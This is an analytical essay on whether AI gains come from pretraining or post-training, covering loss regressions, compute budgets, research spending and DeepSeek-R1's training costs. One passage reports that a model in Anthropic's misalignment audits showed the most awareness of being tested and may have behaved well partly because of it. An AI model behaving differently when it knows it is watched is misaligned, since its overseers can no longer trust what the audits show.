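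Among Anthropic's newest models, too, lower loss does not always mean higher capability. According to 凤凰网, Claude Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243 and scored 177.4, while an unreleased model from August 2026 had a lower loss, 0.238, and scored 175.8. Fable 5.2 had almost the same loss as the unreleased model and scored 3.6 points more. These differences are small, and I would not read much into any single pair, but they suggest that post-training still moves scores by several points even when the base models are much stronger than those of 2024.

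Anthropic also reported a comparison that held post-training roughly fixed and varied the base model. It gave four models of different sizes (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2) the same generation of post-training, then ran automated audits for misaligned behaviour. Models with stronger bases scored better, from 3.19 for Haiku to 2.67 for Fable on a scale where lower is better. Kaplan attributes this to stronger base models generalising better from the same alignment training, which would make pretraining and post-training complements for behaviour as well as for capability. The evidence is preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may partly have behaved well because of the test.

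### Ivanov's regression on open-weight models

Comparisons of a few famous models are easy to cherry-pick. In November 2026, Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the group Aether, used a larger sample in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. It included every open-weight reasoning model with both a published base model and a score on Epoch AI's index, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on the available machine. The resulting 19 models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

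Because the base models are public, Ivanov could measure all their losses on the same text and correct for differences between tokenizers. The text came from after every model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised it. Ivanov then fitted a linear equation:

index score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c is how much higher a model is expected to score than one released a year earlier, when their base models have equal loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

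For comparison, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing one by the other gives

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

with an interval from 35% to 75%. About half of the progress in open-weight models would then have continued with base models no better than before. (Ivanov wanted to know how much a cap on loss could slow AI development.)

The division into halves is rough because the release date stands for everything except the loss that changed over those 18 months, including better post-training, longer answers and training on the outputs of stronger models. For example, a small model from 2026 can have the same loss as a much larger one from early 2025. If the developer trained the small model on answers from a frontier model, the regression attributes the benefit to the release date.

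The regression may also misattribute some pretraining improvements. Bansal and colleagues found that adding mathematical text to pretraining made a small model respond much better to reinforcement learning. If such text raises the finished model's score by more than the drop in average loss would predict, the regression attributes the excess to the release date.

The equation also adds the two effects together, so a year of progress outside pretraining brings the same 6.9 points to a weak base model as to a strong one. The chess experiments suggest that better base models gain more from reinforcement learning. If so, 6.9 is an average that is too low for the strongest models and too high for the weakest.

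Nineteen models from a handful of developers is a small sample for separating the effects of release date and loss, since later models tend to have lower losses. Ivanov tried several variations, and the 52% stayed within the error bars of each, though restricting the sample to one laboratory moved the estimate more. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, or would hold if developers could improve their models only outside pretraining.

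The closed models in the table improved much faster at fixed loss than 6.9 points a year. Claude gained over 10 points in eight months, and the gain from GPT-4o to o3 was about 20 points in eleven months. Most of this difference is probably due to the choice of models. Every model in Ivanov's sample already reasons at length, so the regression measures only the improvement after the one-off jump from reasoning training. For a forecast of the next few years, 6.9 points a year seems the better starting point.

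### OpenAI's return to pretraining

After years of barely moving, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. In an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is wide, at about 4 to 10 times. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model, whose loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, continues the fall.

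A rough calculation shows how this changed the relative value of the two stages. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, so suppose each point requires a reduction of 0.0028. To match o3's 22-point gain through pretraining, OpenAI would have needed to lower the loss by about 0.062. That would have taken nearly three years at the earlier pace, and would take less than five months at the 2026 pace. These figures are only illustrative, because the ratio of points to loss comes from a single pair of models, which may also have differed in their post-training. The sevenfold difference between the two times, however, depends only on the loss data.

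The new pace may not be permanent. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the break fits what was already publicly known. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of improvements, and followed up with larger runs on chips it already had. The steep line would then reflect a period of catching up, and progress should slow once the backlog is used up.

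I find this plausible, and it affects how to interpret the earlier years of flat pretraining. If OpenAI tried to improve its pretraining and failed, the long run of gains at fixed loss shows how much a company can achieve with post-training when it has no better option. It is weak evidence that OpenAI preferred post-training given the costs at the time. OpenAI put so much into pretraining as soon as it could, which suggests that post-training had not removed the need for a better base model.

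Anthropic's progress sped up much less than OpenAI's. Its models' loss fell by 0.034 from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It fell by 0.025 from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the best internal model that November, or about 0.043 a year, roughly 2.4 times as fast. With so few data points, the comparison is mainly a reason not to treat OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration as typical of the industry.

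OpenAI's capability scores did not accelerate by nearly seven times either, as METR also found. This may be because a given fall in loss now adds less capability than it used to, but it could also add more. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss, or floor. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have removed almost half of the avoidable error if the floor for OpenAI's data were 0.60, but less than a quarter if it were 0.30. Pachocki acknowledges that near the floor, small improvements in loss could correspond to large jumps in ability.

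### Doubts about measuring loss on code

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written on the economics of scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. The held-out data are code from OpenAI's own codebase, and recent models train on more code than older ones. A model that has seen more code will predict code better, even if it has improved little at anything else. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but adds that OpenAI admits the data set is small.

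The same concern applies whenever models trained on different data are compared by their loss on a fixed text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public data sets and model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data differed, they compared the models on ten benchmarks instead of by their loss on a fixed text. At 10^19 FLOP, they found that better data had been equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model design to a 3.7-fold increase. If changes in training data also account for much of the improvement in pretraining at the frontier, a test on one type of text will exaggerate the effect of some of those changes and miss others.

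Ivanov's regression provides a partial test. Ivanov measured the open-weight models' losses on three mixtures of text (web, code and miscellaneous), each containing three data sets. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and the 52% estimate hardly changed with the mixture used. Individual data sets agreed less well, which is a reason to distrust a curve based on a single codebase.

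This makes Ord's objection less serious for the comparison at fixed loss, but it does not settle the question about OpenAI, because Ivanov's models are different and the test concerns how loss relates to capability, not the break in February 2026. OpenAI could settle it by publishing the same curve for ordinary web text.

Even on a well-chosen text, loss is an imperfect measure of ability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate model does not always have the lower loss, because loss also depends on confidence. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions, model A is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 99%, while model B is right only 60% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 60%. A's average loss is 0.93 and B's is 0.67, so B has the lower loss despite being less accurate. Large base models are usually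 much better calibrated than A, but the example is a reason to be cautious about a difference as small as the 0.002 between o1 and o3.

### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

A large confound in all the comparisons so far is how much text models generate before they answer. Models released after late 2024 generate far more, so their gains at fixed pretraining include the benefit of that extra computation.

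Ord has argued that most of the recent gains come from letting models write longer answers. He splits a reasoning model's improvement into the gain when its answers are kept to their previous length and the further gain when it may write more. If the second part is much larger, then reinforcement learning has mainly enabled companies to spend more on each answer, and the apparent savings on training compute come with a running cost for as long as the model is used.

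An invented example illustrates both the argument and the main difficulty with it.

| | Answers of 1,000 tokens | Answers of 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 50% | 53% |
| After reasoning training | 56% | 76% |

The total gain is 26 points. Training alone adds 6 points, and longer answers alone add 3. The other 17 appear only when the model has both, so we count them toward whichever change we apply second. Either order is correct, so training's contribution can be reported as 6 or 23 points, and length's as 20 or 3.

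Ord's split uses the first order, which is right for some decisions. A customer who already has access to a reasoning model wants to know how much the extra tokens will improve its results. A developer deciding whether to pay for reasoning training needs to know how much the training will add. For the developer, longer answers and reasoning training are complements, because a model without the training gains little from being told to write more, so most of the gain is unavailable without it.

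The best available measurement, Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also attributes a larger share of the gains to training than Ord does. It found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. That analysis likewise applied the training first, so any gain that required both was attributed to longer thinking. But the model's answers were longer than its predecessor's even without extended thinking, so some of the gain attributed to training came from length. An even split is probably about right for that model, but it is only one model, from early 2025.

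Ord's second argument concerns the cost of further training. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Reinforcement learning provides so little information because its pass-or-fail reward gives the model at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is.

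R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on AIME with training that used a fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining, which would be very unlikely if the number of bits of information were what mattered. A bit about whether a proof or a program works evidently helps much more than a bit about the next word of a web page, at least when the base model can already find the answer. But the first gains from reasoning training came from short problems, and Ord's argument gets stronger as tasks get longer, because an agent that works for hours and receives a single score at the end learns very little per unit of compute.

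Models may also differ in their ability to use long answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December 2026, which proposes that such differences could explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while the capability indices did not. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. Scoring the same models at several fixed answer lengths could test it. If the base models were scored too, the same data would allow Ord's calculation to be done in both orders for the 2026 models.

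## How laboratories divide their spending

To get the best model for its money, a laboratory should move spending to post-training if an extra dollar there would raise the model's score more than an extra dollar of pretraining, and continue until the two returns are equal. Most of the evidence so far, however, concerns the average return per dollar rather than the return on the next dollar. Post-training can have produced very large gains for 2% of the cost of pretraining and still be a poor use of an extra million dollars today.

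### A budget with two stages

Suppose a laboratory has $100 million to divide between pretraining (P) and post-training (Q), both in millions of dollars. Each tenfold increase in pretraining adds 20 points to the model's score, and each tenfold increase in post-training adds 10:

score = constant + 20 × log₁₀(P) + 10 × log₁₀(Q)

These numbers are invented. The laboratory starts with 1% of its budget in post-training.

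| Post-training's share | Points from the next $1 million of post-training | Points from the next $1 million of pretraining | Gain over the starting split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.01 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.09 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 9.2 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.11 | 11.2 |
| 33% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 11.8 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 11.1 |

At the start, a million dollars buys about 35 times as much improvement in post-training as in pretraining. The laboratory therefore moves money from pretraining to post-training, where each additional million buys less than the one before. The returns are equal when 10/Q = 20/P, where Q is post-training spending and P is pretraining spending, which puts a third of the budget in post-training. Further gains from post-training are then no cheaper than those from pretraining, although the technique itself hasn't changed.

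Raising the share from 1% to 10% adds 9.2 of the 11.8 available points, and any share from 20% to 50% comes within a point of the maximum. Laboratories with very different splits may therefore all be close to their maximum scores, so a laboratory's split is only weak evidence about which stage is more productive.

A better post-training recipe does not necessarily justify giving post-training a larger share of the budget. If a new method makes every post-training dollar as effective as three, the score rises by 10 × log₁₀(3), or 4.8 points, at every level of spending. The next million dollars still adds as many points as before, so the best split stays the same. A high compute-equivalent gain can therefore benefit a laboratory greatly without being a reason to spend more on the technique. The share should grow if each tenfold increase in post-training starts to add more points, as happened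 with a better base model in the joint law from the chess experiments.

The example overstates the returns to further spending because it assumes they grow logarithmically, without limit. The curves that Khatri and colleagues measured have ceilings, and a laboratory approaching one should stop spending sooner than the table implies.

According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, reasoning training probably had the higher marginal return in the frontier models of the time. If so, the equal-returns rule implies that laboratories had not finished shifting money to it, or that something other than money was limiting them, possibly a shortage of suitable tasks or a lack of working software for very large reinforcement-learning runs.

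### Post-training's share of training compute

Signal to Noise's *4 AI Numbers that Surprised Me This Week* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writing in January 2025 that spending on the reinforcement-learning stage was still "small for all players". That spending then grew quickly. When OpenAI released o3 in April, it said it had increased reinforcement-learning compute about tenfold since o1. In July xAI said Grok 4's reinforcement learning had run at the scale of its pretraining. Both companies made these claims at product launches and gave no FLOP totals.

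Reasoning training compute rose tenfold from o1 to o3, but it may still have been small compared with pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimated that o1's reasoning training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. If the true figure was 1%, o3's reasoning training used 10% of that pretraining compute, and if it was 8%, o3's used 80%. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, reported two months after o3's release that laboratories generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, which fits the lower end of this range better.

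By January 2026, developers had diverged in how much compute they spent on post-training relative to pretraining. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimate that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5% as much on post-training as on pretraining. They think Google probably spent less than 5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch, and more on Gemini 3, though still little compared with other laboratories. By contrast, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said that post-training one of its models took more compute than pretraining the base model (Digital Applied, 2026).

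Lambert's statement that post-training now takes most of a frontier laboratory's compute goes further than any of these estimates. It is plausible given the growth rates of 2025, but company accounts can't confirm it because they separate research from serving customers without separating the stages of training. The evidence supports a large rise from a very low starting point, with big differences between developers, but not a single figure for the industry.

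### Why a share of FLOP is not a share of money

Counting operations also understates what reinforcement learning costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars for Epoch AI with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed a run achieves. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Utilisation is lower for reinforcement learning because it spends so much time generating text. They put it at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Taking the middle of each range, an operation in reinforcement learning costs between two and five times as much as one in pretraining.

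If a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second rents for $2 an hour, 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million at 25% utilisation. At 5% utilisation, the same amount of compute costs $11 million. Reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did, would therefore have cost as much as pretraining if it ran at 5% utilisation and pretraining ran at 25%.

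The equal-returns rule applies to dollars. A study that finds the best split in FLOP, like the chess experiments, will overstate how much reinforcement learning a laboratory paying for chip time should buy.

### Most research compute goes to experiments

Besides the two uses discussed so far, real laboratories spend money on work before a final training run, and this third use is larger than both. They try ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release.

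Denain and Wu estimated how much this takes. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For each company, Denain and Wu matched a year of this spending to the models released over a year that started one quarter later, since a company pays for a model's development before releasing it. They took each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where the developer had disclosed too little, and converted it into dollars with the formula above. To allow for uncertainty about utilisation, prices and missing FLOP counts, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI's earlier work.

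| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

OpenAI thus spent about nine dollars on other research computing for every dollar on the runs that produced released models. The usual comparison leaves out this other computing. The table counts pretraining and post-training together in each final run, so it doesn't show how the companies split spending between them. If post-training needs as much experimentation as the average at OpenAI, a $10 million post-training run has roughly $100 million of research computing behind it, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it does.

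These percentages measure spending, and the gap between experiments and final training is probably smaller in FLOP. Chips sit idle during experiments while researchers fix failed jobs or decide what to try next, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside computing providers, and including research on its own hardware would lower its percentage for final training.

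Companies behind the frontier might spend proportionally less on experiments because they can see what has worked for others, but the estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they are weak evidence either way. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern and Z.ai does not. However, MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, training's share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. That 12% is too low, because the calculation removes the cost of training Hailuo but keeps the cost of the research behind it.

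Experiments obey the equal-returns rule as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour can be human or AI. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The value of an extra unit of research compute rises by the same factor, because researchers now have more ideas waiting for a test. Tadepalli argues that a laboratory in this position has a strong incentive to buy more compute. Cheaper research labour could therefore increase the computing bill, much as a better base model makes further reinforcement learning more worthwhile.

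### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic released data on its own compute on 17 September 2026. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, this was a few days after Amodei called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the company wants the public to be able to follow: compute allocation, how much research AI does itself, and how well people oversee AI agents.

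EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6% of research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July, and AI-driven research about 12%.

These figures sort compute by purpose, so they do not show post-training's share. Reinforcement learning that discourages harmful answers might count as safety work, while reinforcement learning on code would not. One week is also a short sample for a company whose large training runs start and stop. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down, and it plans to let outside evaluators check them.

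In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic reported spending $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this spending went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. If everything except serving customers was research, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on research compute in those six months.

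Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also reports. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, 10^26 FLOP on the chip in the earlier example costs about $225 million, or less than 4% of the half-year's spending on research compute. The estimate is crude, since Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and would get lower utilisation in reinforcement learning. Its largest models may also have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Still, the cost of several such runs would fit within the range that Denain and Wu found elsewhere, with most of the money going to experiments.

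### Data, experts and training environments

Pretraining could use text already on the internet, but reinforcement learning needs tasks with a way to check the result. Kourabi and Patel report that developers have to build most of these tasks from scratch. FLOP counts don't include the cost of building them.

Some tasks take place in an environment, a piece of software in which the model acts and receives a score. To train a model to order food online, for instance, a developer needs a copy of a delivery website that can handle thousands of attempts at once. Specialist companies build such copies for about $20,000 each. OpenAI has bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost about $6 million, a small sum compared with the roughly $500 million it spent on final training runs in 2024.

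Coding tasks are cheaper to collect, but many candidates have to be discarded. The SWE-rebench project started with 450,000 changes programmers had made to public software projects. For each candidate, a program installed the project and ran its tests before and after the change. It kept the candidate only if at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed afterwards, and no other test broke. After all the filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, or just under 5%. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model. Kourabi and Patel believe that developers have bought defunct start-ups mainly to make coding tasks from their private code.

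Expert labour costs far more. Doctors, lawyers and accountants design tasks, write model solutions and write the rubrics that another language model uses for grading. Patel and Kourabi report that OpenAI engaged more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for a single health benchmark. They put the yearly revenue of Surge, which supplies such experts, at close to $1 billion. A rival, Scale AI, took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Some of this revenue may have come from customers that don't develop language models, but comparing it with OpenAI's $500 million suggests that people are a major cost of post-training.

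The number of tasks can be a misleading guide to cost, because a small data set can take a lot of computing to assemble. One stage of reinforcement learning for Alibaba's Qwen3 used fewer than 4,000 questions. Each had to be new to the model, hard, but within its ability, and finding questions that meet all three conditions takes many trial answers.

Company accounts rarely show these costs separately. Epoch AI divided the expenses of three developers as follows, using press reports for Anthropic and stock exchange filings for the others.

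| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |

Payments for data would fall somewhere in the last row, mixed with salaries, marketing and rent.

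Environments may become cheaper while expert time becomes more expensive, and the price of post-training is likely to differ between laboratories. Demand from every laboratory pushes up the price of both inputs. Progress does too, because once a model can do every task a student could write, the developer needs a specialist to write the next one. But competition may lower the price of environments, since more than 35 companies had begun selling them by January 2026. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with over a dozen of these companies, partly to turn environments into a commodity and bring the price down. OpenAI is building its own team of experts to avoid paying suppliers' margins. Google already owns widely used programs such as Docs, Sheets and Maps, so it has less need to pay for imitations.

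### One base model, several releases

An environment costs the same however many times a developer uses it, so a $20,000 website that helps train four models costs $5,000 per model. Developers also keep records of earlier attempts and use them in later training.

The same applies to base models on a much larger scale. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI used the GPT-4o base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone drove OpenAI's progress for 18 months. The nearly equal losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are consistent with this.

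Suppose a base model costs $100 million and each round of post-training costs $20 million.

| Releases from one base model | Total cost | Cost per release | Post-training's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 million | $120 million | 17% |
| 2 | $140 million | $70 million | 29% |
| 4 | $180 million | $45 million | 44% |

Four releases, each with its own base model, would cost $480 million, or $120 million per release. A developer that already has a base model can produce its next release for only $20 million by post-training that model again, so it has a strong reason to keep doing so until the gains become small.

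Post-training's share rises with every release in the table, even though the price of each stage stays the same. Part of the recorded shift towards post-training may come from this reuse of the base model. Estimates also disagree because of it, since comparing o3's post-training with the full cost of GPT-4o's base gives a much lower share than counting what OpenAI spent in the year it made o3.

A developer that adopts a new base model must also pay to repeat the post-training, a cost the table leaves out. It can reuse the tasks, environments and saved records, but not the changes that reinforcement learning made to the old model's parameters. Replacing the base therefore becomes more expensive as a laboratory spends more on computing for each round of post-training, while spending on tasks makes the replacement easier.

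### Fixed costs and the cost of each answer

Reasoning models changed when laboratories spend money as well as how they divide it. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* describes how, from late 2024, developers scaled up both reinforcement learning, which they pay for before the model earns anything, and the compute used for each answer.

Suppose a laboratory could reach the same quality in two ways. It could spend an extra $500 million to train a larger base model, which would answer in 500 tokens at $20 per million tokens, or one cent an answer. It could also spend $20 million on reasoning training for its existing base model, which would then answer in 10,000 tokens at $5 per million, or five cents an answer.

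The larger model costs $480 million more upfront but saves four cents per answer, so it becomes the cheaper option after 12 billion answers. A service that answers a billion questions a day would reach that total in 12 days, while one that answers a million a day would take about 33 years. On these numbers, using the same post-training technique instead of scale is cheap for the small service but expensive for the large one.

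The large service can reduce the difference by using long reasoning only where it helps. If one question in ten gets the full 10,000 tokens and the rest get 500, the average cost falls to about 0.7 cents, which is less than the larger model costs at any volume. But the short answers will be worse than the larger model's.

Spending on each answer is also less risky than spending on pretraining. A laboratory that spends $500 million on pretraining loses the money if the model disappoints. With long reasoning, much of the cost arises only when someone asks a question, and a paying customer covers it. This could lead a company to prefer reasoning training even when its total cost will be higher. The argument is weaker for free users, who pay nothing and cost the company more with every long answer.

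Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic imply that serving customers took about 60% of its revenue in 2025. In the first half of 2026 the share was under 20%, because serving cost less than a third of $8.945 billion, or under $3 billion. The two figures come from different kinds of source, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it. Longer answers have evidently not made serving the dominant expense at Anthropic. OpenAI used more compute for research than for serving in 2024 and roughly equal amounts for each in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A heavier serving load is unsurprising at OpenAI, which has about a billion users.

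The split between research and serving also differs from the split between training and generating text. When a model generates millions of attempts during reinforcement learning, it does the same kind of computation as when it answers customers, but laboratories record the spending as research.

### Why spending on pretraining continued

Laboratories kept pursuing larger pretraining runs even though post-training was so productive, and the equal-returns rule partly explains why. As laboratories spent more on post-training, each additional dollar bought less, so pretraining became competitive again even though it had not itself improved.

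Total budgets were also growing fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) calculates that the company's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. When a budget quadruples and pretraining's share falls from 90% to 50%, spending on pretraining still more than doubles.

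Pretraining also continued to produce gains. Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google improved significantly by scaling up pretraining while OpenAI was relying on an old base model. OpenAI later returned to pretraining, as the renewed fall in its losses shows.

Epoch AI's index gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154.0, with a margin from 151.5 to 158.4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released a month later, scored 152.0. If Kourabi and Patel are right, Google used a strong new base model and comparatively little post-training, while OpenAI used an old base model and a great deal of post-training. The two companies had different total budgets, and the estimates of their splits come from outside analysts. But the near tie fits the flat region in the budget example, where a laboratory can make up for less of one stage with more of the other over a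 wide range.

A shortage of good tasks gives laboratories another reason to keep pretraining. Spending on reinforcement learning is useful only if there are enough problems of the right difficulty, and experts need time to write them. A laboratory that has used up its tasks can immediately use its idle chips to pretrain a larger base model. Problems that were useless for training because the old model always failed them can then become useful with the stronger one.

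## What developers with smaller budgets have achieved

A developer who can't afford a frontier pretraining run can still build on the results of one. Open-weight models are already pretrained, and a developer can generate training answers with a stronger model for the price of its tokens. Most reports of a cheap, strong model therefore involve both the money the developer spent and a larger amount that someone spent earlier. We need to count both to judge how far post-training can replace scale.

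### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's family of base models, on answers from ChatGPT. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models.

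"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes a low-cost attempt to imitate ChatGPT. The researchers gathered about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from public chat servers. They then fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this text, which a single server with eight GPUs could handle.

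Paid raters compared answers to 255 new prompts and judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But more imitation data hardly raised the ratings, and scores on tests of knowledge and coding stayed flat or fell. The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA model did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% afterwards, while a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt also used a list 83% of the time. One imitation model explained a point about reinforcement learning in neat, confident bullet points that were completely wrong.

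Imitating one narrow skill worked much better. Starting from ten trivia questions, the team had ChatGPT write 6,000 more with answers, and fine-tuned the same base models on those alone. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, which tests the kind of facts found in Wikipedia.

| Base model | No imitation | Broad imitation | Narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
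| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | | |

For the larger model, narrow imitation closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA and ChatGPT, while broad imitation lowered the score by 5. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that small developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. They thought closing the gap on all tasks would take either a stronger base model or an unwieldy amount of data. By 2025 small developers could get both strong base models and large datasets for free, along with long written-out reasoning to train on, which ChatGPT had not offered in 2023.

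### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

DeepSeek's R1 became famous as a cheap rival to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published the chip time for training R1's base model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the chip time for the reasoning training that followed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Both papers assume a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, the Nvidia chip DeepSeek used.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
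|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the V3 base model | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending it to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3's own post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows, which cover R1 itself, add up to $294,000, or 5% of the total of about $5.9 million. DeepSeek paid for every row, but because it released the base model's parameters, anyone else with the recipe and the training data could have repeated the work in the last three rows without paying for the first three.

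Neither bill includes experiments. The V3 report explicitly leaves out earlier research, and the R1 team first tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model using other chips. The team also tried scoring each step of a solution and searching through partial answers as a chess program does, but both approaches failed. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs took 10% to 23% of research compute. If DeepSeek was similar, V3 and R1 together needed roughly $26 million to $59 million of computing, far below OpenAI's $5 billion for 2024 but well above the price in the headlines.

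*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the study, describes how R1-Zero was trained without worked examples. The model was rewarded only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. Over 10,400 steps, its score on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised that to 86.7%.

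DeepSeek's hours also make this training look cheaper than outsiders had thought. Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, but the table puts it at less than 4% of the chip time. The published settings lead to a similar figure. Each step used 512 attempts, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every attempt had reached its limit, the model would have written about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. Allow ten operations per active parameter for each token, as in the chess experiments:

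10 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2.1 × 10^11) ≈ 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP

That is 2.4% of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that the six-operations rule gives for pretraining. Attention over long answers would raise this share, but most attempts must have stopped well short of the limit. So a fifth is probably too high, as is any dollar estimate based on it.

The remaining $92,000, which turned R1-Zero into R1, bought a different kind of improvement.

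| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
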